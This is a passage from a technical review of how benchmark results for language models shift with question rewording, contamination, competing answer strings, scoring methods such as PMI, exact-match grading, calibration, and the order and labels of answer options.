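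Older models were very sensitive even to prompt changes that kept the wording the same. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) varied layout features such as capitalization, spacing and option numbering in prompts that contained worked examples. LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points across layouts. The problem persisted with larger models, more examples and instruction tuning. Layouts that suited one model often did not suit another, so the bad layouts were not simply harder to read. Some of the range may come from scoring, since Hua and colleagues found that swings almost as large nearly disappeared when a language model graded written answers.

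Newer models still react to such changes, though usually less. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks in four ways. The table gives the loss in accuracy, in percentage points, under the most harmful change of each kind:

| Model | Typos and spacing errors | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
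|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Apart from GPT-5, the models' performance fell little when questions were paraphrased. The models may be robust to paraphrase, but Romanou and colleagues point out that GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions easier by using more standard language. A small average loss can also hide many changed answers, as it did in the tests by Faghih and colleagues.

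### Familiar questions and difficult ones

Benchmark questions are public, so a model's training data may include them, perhaps with the answers. Researchers call this contamination. A model that does better on a question because its exact wording was in the training data could lose that advantage when the wording changes.

The results in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* would fit this explanation. The study tested 34 models on five rewordings of each of about 53,000 questions from six benchmarks. On MMLU, 28 models did worse on the rewordings than on the original questions, five did about as well and one did better. The ranking of the models barely changed. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated, stayed above 0.9 on every benchmark. But stable rankings aren't evidence against contamination, because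 models that had all read the same public questions could all lose a similar amount of accuracy.

The study looked for signs of contamination by comparing older and newer benchmarks, since older questions have had more time to spread. More models did worse after rewording on the older benchmarks, but the correlation was weak (−0.33) and, unsurprisingly with only six benchmarks, not significant.

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, argue more strongly for contamination, but their evidence is weaker. They reworded 100 MMLU questions and found that the average accuracy of six models fell from 61.5% to 56.4%. Qwen3-235B lost 13.5 points, while GPT-4o, which had written the rewordings, gained 8.9. When the questions also described people and things indirectly instead of naming them, accuracy fell most in law and ethics. They link this to how often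 they found MMLU questions online. Their figures don't support this link well, because the humanities, which include ethics, had the lowest share of questions found online (10.3%), and science and mathematics had the highest (18.1%).

*From Small to Large* (2026) compared medical questions that a model could reconstruct with ones it could not. Twelve models scored on average 7.4 points higher on the reconstructable questions with answer options, and 14.5 points higher without them. Familiarity and accuracy were therefore correlated, but this doesn't show that the models had memorised the answers, because a widely copied question probably concerns a widely discussed fact, which models would be more likely to get right anyway.

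Familiarity can also affect scores even when no test question has leaked into the training data. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, models trained on the same documents in different wordings or languages scored more than two points apart on standard multiple-choice tests. A model may do better on a benchmark whose style resembles its training text.

The main alternative explanation to contamination is difficulty. If a model is almost evenly split between Canberra and Sydney, any small change to the question can change its answer, whether or not it has seen the question before. Romanou and colleagues offer a way to measure this sensitivity. They divide the variance of a model's grades into variance between questions and variance between versions of the same question. A question that the model answers correctly in a share p of its versions contributes p(1 − p) to the within-question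 variance. This contribution is zero if the model is always right or always wrong, and greatest at p = 0.5. For some models, within-question variance made up as much as half of the total, although this includes the effects of typos and other changes besides paraphrase.

If difficulty causes answers to change, rewording should both gain and lose correct answers, whereas if contamination is the cause, it should mostly lose them. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 lost about as many correct answers through rewording as it gained, so contamination can't be the whole explanation there. On GSM8K, however, average accuracy across all wordings was 3.3 to 6.4 points below accuracy on the original wording for every one of the 13 models that Faghih and colleagues tested. On SimpleQA, no model lost more than 2.4 points.

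GSM8K is older and better known than SimpleQA, so contamination may contribute to the loss. But the models started with far more correct answers on GSM8K, and human judges disagreed with the automatic check on 7.6% of its rewordings. A faulty rewording will mostly turn right answers into wrong ones, so bad rewordings alone could produce a loss of this size. A cleaner test would compare the loss on public questions with the loss on equally hard questions written after the models' training.

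### Awkward templates and retrieved documents

Some rewordings are awkward English. ParaRel, a collection by Elazar and colleagues, inserts names into fixed templates, which can produce sentences such as "Anne Redpath died at Edinburgh" or "Solar Mass is named after Sun". In *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023) found that awkward templates and awkward answers both affected the consistency of every model they tested. They suspect that models learn fluent form before they learn facts, and so may give a wrong answer because it makes a smoother sentence. Part of the inconsistency also comes from the test itself, because ParaRel permits both "biology" and "science" as answers for a person's field of work but counts a switch between them as a contradiction.

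Hagström and colleagues removed duplicate and ambiguous facts from ParaRel and used the rest to test whether larger models are more consistent. Consistency across paraphrases rose only slightly with size, from 67% for LLaMA with 7 billion parameters to 71% for the version with 65 billion, or about one percentage point per doubling.

Letting a model look things up helped more. Atlas, a model with only 330 million parameters in its base version, retrieves 20 passages of Wikipedia before it answers. Different rewordings led it to different passages, with an average overlap of about half. Hagström and colleagues then controlled which passages it received:

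| Passages given to Atlas | Paraphrase consistency | Correct on all wordings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| Its own search results for each wording | 74% | 42% |
| The same relevant passages for every wording | 79% | 48% |
| The same passages about a different subject for every wording | 61% | 23% |

Changes in the search results account for some of the inconsistency. But even when given identical, relevant passages, Atlas gave different answers to 21% of paraphrase pairs, so the wording of the question must also affect how the model uses them. The comparison with LLaMA is less certain because the two models had different training data.

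### The average rewording and the worst one

Most of these studies measure the effect of a typical rewording, but others look for rewordings that make the model fail. Liang, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, describes work by a group there that searches for natural-sounding rewordings that lead to wrong answers. The group found them for many questions that open and commercial models had answered correctly. Making a question slightly longer or more detailed was often enough to produce a wrong answer.

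A model can have a low average failure rate and a high worst-case rate. The average rate is the chance that the model fails on a randomly chosen rewording, while the worst-case rate is the share of questions with at least one rewording that makes it fail. Suppose the average rate is 5%. If all questions carry the same risk and each rewording is independent, a long search will find a failure for almost every question. If instead the model fails half the time on one question in ten and never on the others, a search can find failures for at most 10% of questions.

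The average rate is the better guide for someone who asks a question once in their own words. The worst-case rate matters more when a person can keep rephrasing until the model makes a mistake, or when a developer wants to guarantee that it won't.

Worst-case searches also need stricter checks on meaning. If one rewording in a hundred changes the question without anyone noticing, it will hardly affect an average. But a long search will probably find and select such a rewording, because a changed question often has a different answer.

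## Competition between different strings for the same answer

The same answer can also be worded in different ways. A model can name the capital of Australia with "Canberra", "It's Canberra" or "The capital is Canberra", and each string has its own probability. Evaluators often score only one of these strings. Many who take the option with the highest P(y | x) as the model's choice leave the list of options out of the prompt, so nothing steers the model towards the listed strings and away from their synonyms.

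### "Whirlpool bath" against "puddle"

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, gave an example from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. The question asks what someone who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options are "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". A model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", a good answer that isn't listed. Because the probabilities of all possible replies add up to one, this leaves little for the rarer phrase "whirlpool bath", and the model can score "puddle" higher. Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition.

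A model's ranking of two factual answers can change when one of them is reworded. When asked which North American nation has the most people, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but gave "Canada" a higher probability than "U.S. of A.", even though "USA" and "U.S. of A." name the same country.

Holtzman and colleagues compared several ways of scoring an option y with m tokens, including these three:

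- Raw score: P(y | x)
- Length-normalised score: log P(y | x) / m
- Domain-conditional PMI: log [P(y | x) / P(y | d)]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much the question raises the probability of the answer. The standard formula divides by P(y), the probability of the answer with no context, but the models' estimates of P(y) varied wildly. Holtzman and colleagues therefore replaced the empty context with a short string d that only indicates the kind of text to expect. For CommonsenseQA, d is "? the answer is:".

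Here is an example with invented probabilities, in which "whirlpool bath" has two tokens and the other strings have one:

| String | P(y \| x) | Log probability per token | P(y \| d) | P(y \| x) / P(y \| d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bathtub (not an option) | 0.4 | −0.92 | 0.0004 | 1,000 |
| puddle | 0.02 | −3.91 | 0.0002 | 100 |
| whirlpool bath | 0.00005 | −4.95 | 0.0000001 | 500 |

"Puddle" has the highest raw and length-normalised scores, but "whirlpool bath" has the highest PMI because the question makes it 500 times more probable, compared with 100 times for "puddle".

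By Bayes' rule, P(y | x) / P(y) equals P(x | y) / P(x). P(x) is the same for every option, so ranking options by PMI is equivalent to ranking them by P(x | y), the probability of the question given the answer. The question can be probable given "bathtub" and also given "whirlpool bath", because a high probability for one doesn't lower the other.

Holtzman and colleagues tested this idea on COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects. One item asks whether "The bar closed because" should continue with "it was crowded" or "it was 3 AM". They reversed such items so that the model scored "the bar closed" after each possible cause. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the log probability of the answer from about −16 to −20 in the original version, but the log probability of "the bar closed" in the reversed version stayed at about −12.

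Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition is the main reason raw scores do worse than PMI. The accuracy figures are weaker evidence for this. Averaged over eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, raw scoring got 71.9% on the original questions and 72.7% on the reversed ones, while PMI got 74.8% on the originals. Removing the competition recovered only about a quarter of PMI's advantage. They suggest that the reversed sentences were less natural, which may have hidden part of the gain.

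### Where PMI helped and where it hurt

These are some of the results, in per cent, for the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters). The "no question" column gives the accuracy of choosing the option with the highest P(y | d).

| Test | Chance | No question | Raw | Length-normalised | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 25 | 10.6 | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 16.3 | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
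| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 25 | 22.6 | 40.2 | 43.2 | 45.5 |
| COPA | 50 | 56.0 | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 25 | 36.2 | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag (how a passage continues) | 25 | 43.5 | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

PMI was best or tied for best on 10 of the 16 datasets. It did badly on ARC-Easy, where Holtzman and colleagues found that many correct answers were stock phrases. Such phrases are probable even without the question, and PMI removes that advantage. In HellaSwag, many wrong endings are strange in themselves, so an ending's own probability is a useful clue that PMI discards.

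The "no question" column suggests that PMI can also help for reasons unrelated to synonyms. On OpenBookQA, the option that is most probable without the question is right far less often than chance. The correct answers tend to be rarer strings than the wrong ones, and PMI corrects for that whether or not the correct answers have synonyms. COPA doesn't fit this pattern, but a gain in accuracy still doesn't show that competition caused the earlier errors.

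### A limit on the effect of competition

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, set out to measure competition separately from accuracy. For each option ℓ in the list L, they define an equivalence class G(ℓ), which contains ℓ and all its synonyms. The amount of competition is the probability that falls on the unlisted synonyms:

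SFC = Σ [P(G(ℓ) | x) − P(ℓ | x)], summed over all options ℓ in L.

A choice free of competition would be the option whose whole class has the highest probability. Nobody can list every synonym, so in practice this choice is usually impossible to compute. But the total probability on the listed answers, which Wiegreffe and colleagues call PMA, is easy to compute:

PMA = Σ P(ℓ | x), summed over the same options.

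The classes' total probability cannot exceed 1, so SFC is at most 1 − PMA. SFC can be lower, because some of the remaining probability may belong to replies such as "I don't know", which are not synonyms of any option.

Competition cannot have changed the model's choice if

1 − PMA < P(top option | x) − P(second option | x).

Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35. PMA is then 0.90, leaving 0.10 for all other strings. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", its total would be only 0.45, still below 0.55. If the probabilities were 0.48 and 0.42, the same 0.10 could raise "puddle" to 0.52. The condition would then fail, though "whirlpool bath" might still have the higher total once all synonyms were counted.

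The argument assumes that no option is the beginning of another, as "2" is of "200". The usual calculation of P("2" | x) includes every reply that starts with that token, so if one option began another, their probabilities could overlap and add up to more than 1. For the same reason, "Canberra, of course" counts towards "Canberra", while "It's Canberra" competes with it.

### Showing the options

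The simplest way to move probability onto the listed answers is to put them in the prompt. Wiegreffe and colleagues tried this with six models on three tests. The table shows results, in per cent, for three of the models on CommonsenseQA when the prompt also contained one worked example. OPT and davinci are base models, while text-davinci-003 was further trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Options in the prompt | PMA | Questions competition could not affect | Accuracy | Accuracy with PMI |
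|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | none | 1.6 | 0.0 | 57.4 | 57.6 |
| OPT 30B | plain list | 75.8 | 29.4 | 35.4 | 20.2 |
| OPT 30B | lettered | 97.3 | 54.6 | 18.4 | 17.2 |
| GPT-3 davinci | none | 4.6 | 1.8 | 63.5 | 68.6 |
| GPT-3 davinci | plain list | 85.6 | 61.8 | 51.3 | 29.2 |
| GPT-3 davinci | lettered | 98.5 | 87.7 | 48.3 | 21.7 |
| text-davinci-003 | none | 13.6 | 11.6 | 71.4 | 75.2 |
| text-davinci-003 | plain list | 93.0 | 92.8 | 79.8 | 76.8 |
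| text-davinci-003 | lettered | 100.0 | 100.0 | 79.4 | 77.0 |

Showing the answer options removed most of the possible competition between strings in all three models, but improved accuracy only for text-davinci-003. OPT 30B's accuracy fell from 57.4% to 18.4%, slightly below chance.

A list of options shows a model which strings are acceptable, but the model still has to choose the right one. Wiegreffe and colleagues separated these two effects on MMLU by leaving out the question or the options. Adding the options raised the average probability on the listed answers (PMA) from 0% to 67%, even without a question. Adding the question raised PMA by only about three percentage points, but accuracy by about twelve. A model can therefore put almost all its probability on the listed answers while choosing among them nearly at random.

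Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that base models do better with a bare question because it most resembles the text prediction they learned in training. A lettered list also requires the model to connect each letter with its answer, and it introduces biases towards particular letters and positions. But the letters don't fully explain the drop, since OPT's accuracy also fell to 35.4% with a plain, unlettered list.

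PMI did very badly when the prompt listed the options, probably because P(y | d) came from a prompt without them. When the list contains a rare phrase, the model can easily repeat it, so the phrase's probability rises far above P(y | d), whether or not it is the right answer.

Unlike raw scoring, which penalises answers with many wordings, PMI penalises answers to many questions, even when the options are hidden. It ranks answers by P(x | y), so all the questions that share an answer compete for probability. Suppose the question is which Australian city hosted the 2000 Olympics, and a model gives Sydney a probability of 0.8 and Canberra 0.05. Sydney is the answer to many questions, so its P(y | d) is 0.02, compared with 0.001 for Canberra. The ratio is 40 for Sydney and 50 for Canberra, so PMI selects Canberra.

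### Scoring base models today

Evaluators still score base models by string probability, particularly small ones and those early in training, although GPT-3 and OPT no longer represent what current models can do. In *OLMES*, a proposed standard for such tests, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) found that the weaker half of their 15 models performed close to chance on ARC-Challenge when the prompt showed lettered options, but better than chance when it didn't. Hiding the options lowered Llama-3 70B's accuracy from 93.7% to 69.0%. Their standard is to run both versions and report the better result.

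It also prescribes PMI for ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, because their answers often contain unusual phrases. PMI was the best correction for all 15 models on OpenBookQA, but for only eight on CommonsenseQA. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) applies it to the same three tests, and *FineWeb2* (2025) uses it for harder tests when comparing training data. Length normalisation also remains common, and *Global PIQA* (2025) uses it for base models. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) notes that closed models have to write out their answers because evaluators cannot see their probabilities.

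*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* compares how well these methods track a model's progress during training, using pairs of test setups that differ in only one respect. Hiding the options gave the more informative result in 76% of comparisons for 26 models with two billion parameters, and in 61% for three models with seven to nine billion. PMI was good at distinguishing the small models from chance, but its scores rose less steadily with training than those from other methods. With the larger models, PMI also lost its advantage in distinguishing models from chance.

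These choices can change individual answers as well as averages. In *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026), three scoring rules agreed on the chosen option only 58.0% and 63.4% of the time in two comparisons. The researchers had chosen PMI in advance, which prevented them from picking a rule based on its results.

A newer method scores several wordings of each answer. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Claude wrote five alternatives for every option, and the evaluators gave each option the probability of its best wording. This reduced the gap between models trained on the same knowledge from over two points to less than one. PMI had reduced such a gap only slightly.

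The study also found that accuracy rose when only the correct answer was scored using its best wording. The gain is given as 5 to 8 points in the summary and about 8% to 14% in the detailed results. The study presents this as evidence that the models knew many of the answers they had seemed to get wrong. But the correct answer had up to six chances to score highly and each wrong answer had only one, which would raise even a guessing model's accuracy. When only the wrong answers had this advantage, accuracy fell by a similar amount. The final method is much fairer because it uses the best wording for every option.

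The method still doesn't fully remove competition, because it takes the highest probability in each class instead of the sum. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.1 on each of five strings and a wrong answer has 0.2 on a single string, the method scores the wrong answer at 0.2 and the correct one at 0.1, although the correct one has 0.5 in total.

### Exact matching of free-text answers

When a model writes its own answer, it can use any string, but exact-match grading accepts only a string identical to a reference answer. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives the example of a reference that reads "Federal Bureau of Investigation" and a model that replies "the FBI" or "F.B.I.". A model that used the full name under one wording of the question and the abbreviation under another would appear to change its claim when it had not.

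Graders usually reduce the problem by ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles, and by accepting a list of aliases. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) did all of this and still found that exact matching rejected correct answers that contained extra words. For one type of fact in *Inside-Out* (2025), 669 answers matched the reference exactly and a language model judge accepted another 2,887, so exact matching found only 19% of the answers that counted as correct.

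Looser matching can instead accept wrong answers. *Not One Belief* (2026) accepts any reply that contains the reference as whole words, and notes that this would give credit for "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper" when the answer is Hopper. *KnowledgeBerg* (2026) matches strings first and sends only the unmatched answers to a language model. But *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that a judge that relies on the reference list can still miss a correct answer that is less specific than any on the list.

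Even with perfect grading, competition would still affect the answers a model generates. Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.3, "It's Canberra" 0.3 and "Sydney" 0.4. Greedy decoding returns "Sydney", although the two Canberra replies total 0.6. If a new wording asks for the name only, the 0.3 on "It's Canberra" may move to "Canberra", which changes the greedy answer to "Canberra" even though the model's total probability for each city is the same. Holtzman and colleagues left the effect of competition on generated text to later work.

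### Confidence in a string and confidence in a claim

Researchers also use string probabilities to estimate how confident a model is. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, point out that a model may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". If each has a probability of 0.3, the model is 90% confident in Paris, but an estimate based on any one string would be only 30%.

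Nakkiran and colleagues estimate the total by sampling many replies at temperature 1. Another language model reduces each reply to a short answer, and the confidence in an answer is the share of replies that give it. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) defines confidence in the same way. Semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's answers vary in meaning, also relies on grouping strings that mean the same thing.

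Nakkiran and colleagues then checked whether this confidence matched accuracy, meaning that a model would be right on about 70% of the questions where its confidence was 70%. Base models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters were well calibrated when they replied with a word or a sentence. Instruction-tuned models were not reliably calibrated, and neither were base models that reasoned step by step before answering. Grouping the strings gives a better measure of how often a model will make a claim, but for the models most people use, this frequency may still be a poor guide to whether the claim is true.

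The probability of the final answer can also mislead when a model reasons before answering. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) observes that in mathematics, a model that has made a mistake in its working may give the resulting answer a very high probability. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) uses a correction similar to PMI. The result is no longer a probability, so a separate step has to convert it into one.

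Some replies are also hard to group. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, ask how to treat "probably heads" as a prediction about a coin, since it supports heads less strongly than "heads" does. They argue that a model should instead state its probabilities in its reply. This avoids adding up strings but measures something different. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) warns against assuming that a stated number equals the probability of the text.

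Researchers testing stability can mistake a change in style for a change in confidence. Suppose a model answers a plain question about Australia's capital with "Canberra" 90% of the time. When the question is reworded, it answers "Canberra" 30% of the time and "It's Canberra" 60% of the time. A researcher who tracks only the first string will report that confidence fell by two thirds, even though the model's confidence in the claim was 90% under both wordings.

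## The order and labels of answer options

A prompt that lists answer options puts them in an order and usually labels each one. Neither the order nor the labels should affect the answer. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Ok, Park and Lee (2026) asked Phi-3-mini, a small model, which type of energy a radiator gives off. The options were heat, light, solar and electrical, and the model chose A, heat. They then rotated the list to put "electrical", "solar" and "light" at A in turn, and the model chose A every time.

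A model like this may have a position bias, which is a preference for an option because of its place in the list, or a label bias, which is a preference for an option because of its letter or symbol. In an ordinary list A always comes first, so answers to the radiator question cannot show which bias is present. Either bias can appear with only two options, including yes and no.

### Separating the place from the letter

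Suppose the options for Australia's capital are (A) Sydney (B) Canberra (C) Melbourne (D) Perth. A researcher can change the list in three ways:

- Swap the contents, so that A is Canberra and B is Sydney. A model that picks A both times is not choosing by content, but it could be following either the place or the letter.
- Move the labels, so that the list reads (B) Sydney (D) Canberra (A) Melbourne (C) Perth. Over many questions, a model with a position bias will keep favouring the same place, and one with a label bias will keep favouring the same letter.
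- Remove the labels and have the model reply with the text of an option. Any remaining preference for a place is position bias.

In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models, all now long superseded. On 1,000 MMLU questions whose right answers were spread evenly over the letters, LLaMA-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. Its accuracy on the full test was 53.1% with the original order. This rose to 68.2% when every right answer was at A and fell to 41.2% when every right answer was at D.

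To measure the bias, Zheng and colleagues computed a model's accuracy separately for the questions whose right answer was A, B, C or D, and took the standard deviation of the four figures. These are the results for GPT-3.5, in percentage points for the standard deviation and per cent for accuracy:

| Labels | MMLU: standard deviation | MMLU: accuracy | ARC-Challenge: standard deviation | ARC-Challenge: accuracy |
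|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D in order | 5.5 | 67.2 | 3.3 | 84.3 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 in order | 3.8 | 65.8 | 2.1 | 82.3 |
| A, B, C, D shuffled | 5.1 | 63.9 | 3.7 | 80.3 |
| None | 1.0 | 66.7 | 0.6 | 84.9 |

Shuffling the labels puts each letter in every position, so a preference for a position averages out. The imbalance between letters hardly changed when the labels were shuffled and nearly disappeared when they were removed, and both results point to label bias. Zheng and colleagues conclude that label bias is the main cause of the imbalance and that position bias is real but irregular.

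Removing the labels also changed the form of the reply, so the test does not fully isolate the effect of the labels. GPT-3.5 had to write out the whole option, and for the open models the researchers compared the probabilities of the option texts, corrected for length. The result also varied between models. LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B kept a pronounced bias without labels, and the bias of two Llama-2 models rose slightly on MMLU and ARC-Challenge.

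At about the same time, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka reported the same sensitivity to order in GPT-4 and InstructGPT and attributed it partly to position. Zheng and colleagues object that the two never varied the labels, so their evidence could not distinguish a preference for the first position from a preference for the label A.

A newer test favours position over labels as the source of the bias. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) used 400 questions from a Ukrainian examination for judges, but showed the models only the answer options. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first option 9.2% of the time with Latin letters, 9.8% with Cyrillic letters and 9.0% with digits. If the low rate were due to the letter A, it should have risen when digits replaced letters. The labels did affect the last option, which the model chose 41.5% of the time with Latin letters, 47.7% with Cyrillic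 letters and 31.0% with digits.

However, Ovcharov kept every set of labels in its usual order. "A" and "1" both mark the start of a sequence, so Sonnet could be avoiding whichever label means "first". Ruling that out would require shuffled labels like those used by Zheng and colleagues.

Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, varied the labels and order of the answer options, separately and together, with Claude 3 Haiku on MMLU. Removing the labels lowered accuracy from 67.6% to 67.1%, randomising the order lowered it to 64.6%, and doing both lowered it to 23.8%. The last figure is below the 25% expected from random guessing, so a fault in matching replies to options seems more likely than their explanation, that the model could no longer rely on shortcuts.

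### Splitting a choice into two preferences

An evaluator who only wants to remove the bias doesn't need to know whether it comes from the place or the letter. Zheng and colleagues treat the two together as a prior, meaning the model's preference for each label before the content of the options comes into play. Their method, PriDe, assumes that the observed probability of a label is a product:

P(label | question, order) = prior(label) × content(option at that label) / Z,

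where Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a question has two options, and a model chooses A 70% of the time when A holds the right answer and 55% of the time when it holds the wrong one. Let a be the prior for A and c the content preference for the right answer. The odds of choosing A in the two orders are then

a/(1 − a) × c/(1 − c) = 0.70/0.30 = 2.33

a/(1 − a) × (1 − c)/c = 0.55/0.45 = 1.22.

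Multiplying the equations cancels the content preference and leaves (a/(1 − a))² = 2.85, so a is about 0.63. Dividing the first by the second cancels the prior and leaves (c/(1 − c))² = 1.91, so c is about 0.58. The model's bias towards A is therefore stronger than its preference for the right answer. If it always returned the more probable letter, it would answer A in both orders and be right in only one. Removing the prior makes the right answer the more probable one in both orders.

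The same prior matters much less when the model has a stronger content preference. If c were 0.95, the model would choose the right answer 97% of the time when it was at A and 92% when it was at B, so the more probable letter would be right in both orders. This fits Ok and colleagues' finding that, in 41 open models, answers changed with the order mostly on questions where the two leading options had similar probabilities. When a question whose answer changed is compared with one whose answer didn't, the first has the smaller gap between those probabilities about 85% of the time.

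With more options, PriDe averages the logarithm of each label's probability over several orders and rescales the results to add up to one. Each option appears equally often under each label, so the options' content adds the same amount to every label's average, and rescaling removes it. The calculation doesn't require knowing which answer is right.

Zheng and colleagues call the content part the model's "true belief about the option content". That interpretation depends on the assumption that neither the prior nor the content preference changes with the order of the options. This assumption can't be tested with two options, because two unknowns can always be fitted to two observed probabilities. Four options in four orders give twelve independent probabilities but only six unknowns, so the product of the prior and the content preference can fail to match the data.

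### The cost of correcting for order

The most thorough correction is full permutation. The evaluator asks the question with the options in every possible order, adds up each option's probability across the orders, and picks the option with the highest total. This takes n! runs for n options. Cyclic permutation takes only n runs, one for each rotation of the list, and still puts every option at every label once.

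PriDe runs the rotations on a small sample of questions, averages the priors it finds there, and divides that average out of a single run on each remaining question. A fourth method asks each question in one order and its reverse, then multiplies the two probabilities for each option. For 1,000 questions with four options, the costs are:

| Method | Runs per question | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| One order, no correction | 1 | 1,000 |
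| Full permutation | 24 | 24,000 |
| Cyclic permutation | 4 | 4,000 |
| An order and its reverse | 2 | 2,000 |
| PriDe with a 5% sample | 4 for the sample, 1 for the rest | 1,150 |

PriDe takes little compute only if the evaluator can see the model's probabilities. These were unavailable for GPT-3.5, so Zheng and colleagues estimated them from 100 sampled answers.

Cyclic permutation leaves some sensitivity to order, because most orders are not rotations of the original. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on the four rotations of each list and the four rotations of its reverse. Across the eight orders, the smaller model changed its answer at least once on 77% of questions and the larger on 55%. Averaging over four rotations raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points for the smaller model and 3.8 for the larger. But averaging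 over the original rotations gave a different answer from averaging over the reversed ones on 19% of questions for the smaller model and 15% for the larger.

Ok and colleagues compared the cheaper methods on questions with at least three options. The spread is the difference in accuracy between the best and the worst position for the right answer. The other columns give percentage points or shares of questions, averaged over models and tests:

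| Method | Spread | Answers that stopped changing with order | Answers that started changing | Gain in accuracy | Rise in questions with the same wrong answer in every order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | – | – | – | – |
| PriDe | 9.6 | 3.5% | 2.7% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Order and reverse | 8.2 | 15.9% | 0.9% | 2.8 | 6.2 |
| PriDe, then order and reverse | 5.3 | 16.7% | 1.0% | 2.9 | 6.6 |

PriDe and the reversal method reduce the spread by similar amounts, but PriDe leaves almost as many unstable answers as before. It mostly changes which letters those answers fall on. If its product formula held exactly and each question's own prior were known, each question's answers would all agree. Applying one average prior to every question may cause part of the remaining instability, although Ok and colleagues did not separate the possible causes.

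The reversal method stabilises many more answers, but about two in five of those answers are wrong. Averaging over orders, like voting over rewordings, can make a model's answers more consistent without making them correct.

Jeong and colleagues correct the test instead of the model's probabilities. They estimate the model's preference for each position from prompts with no meaningful content, then put the right answer more often in the positions the model seldom chooses. Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy fell from 67.0% to 53.3% when the right answers were only in its least favoured positions.

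But a model that ignores content scores exactly 25% when right answers are spread evenly across four options, whichever letters it prefers. If it chose A, B, C and D 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time, placing right answers in inverse proportion to those rates would lower its score to 19%. The method would therefore penalise a biased model more than neutralise its bias.

### Position bias in newer models

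Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, give a more current picture. They ran about 14,000 MMLU questions four times, with the right answer always at A, then at B, C and D. They used four kinds of prompt, with and without five worked examples and with and without step-by-step reasoning. These are the spreads in accuracy, in percentage points, for six of their eight models with thinking mode off:

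| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, five examples | Step by step | Step by step, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

The 56.9-point gap for Qwen3-1.7B is between questions with the right answer at A and questions with the right answer at B. Li and colleagues suggest that worked examples can add bias, for instance if the right answers in the examples are unevenly spread over the letters. Zheng and colleagues had also seen examples change which letter a model favoured.

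The results only partly support Li and colleagues' conclusion that larger models are less biased. The smallest model had the worst result, but Qwen3-235B had a wider spread than Qwen3-32B under both direct prompts, and DeepSeek-V4 had a wider spread than DeepSeek-V3.2 without examples. Step-by-step reasoning made a clearer difference than size, except for GPT-5.2, whose spread was widest with both examples and reasoning.

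A model with a small spread in English can have a large one in another language. With step-by-step prompts, GPT-5.2's spread was 3.6 points in English, 4.1 in Spanish and 20.8 in Chinese. DeepSeek-V4's was 2.2 in Chinese. A spread of 20.8 points is far too large to be sampling error, even though the Chinese test had only 1,425 questions, and Li and colleagues do not explain it.

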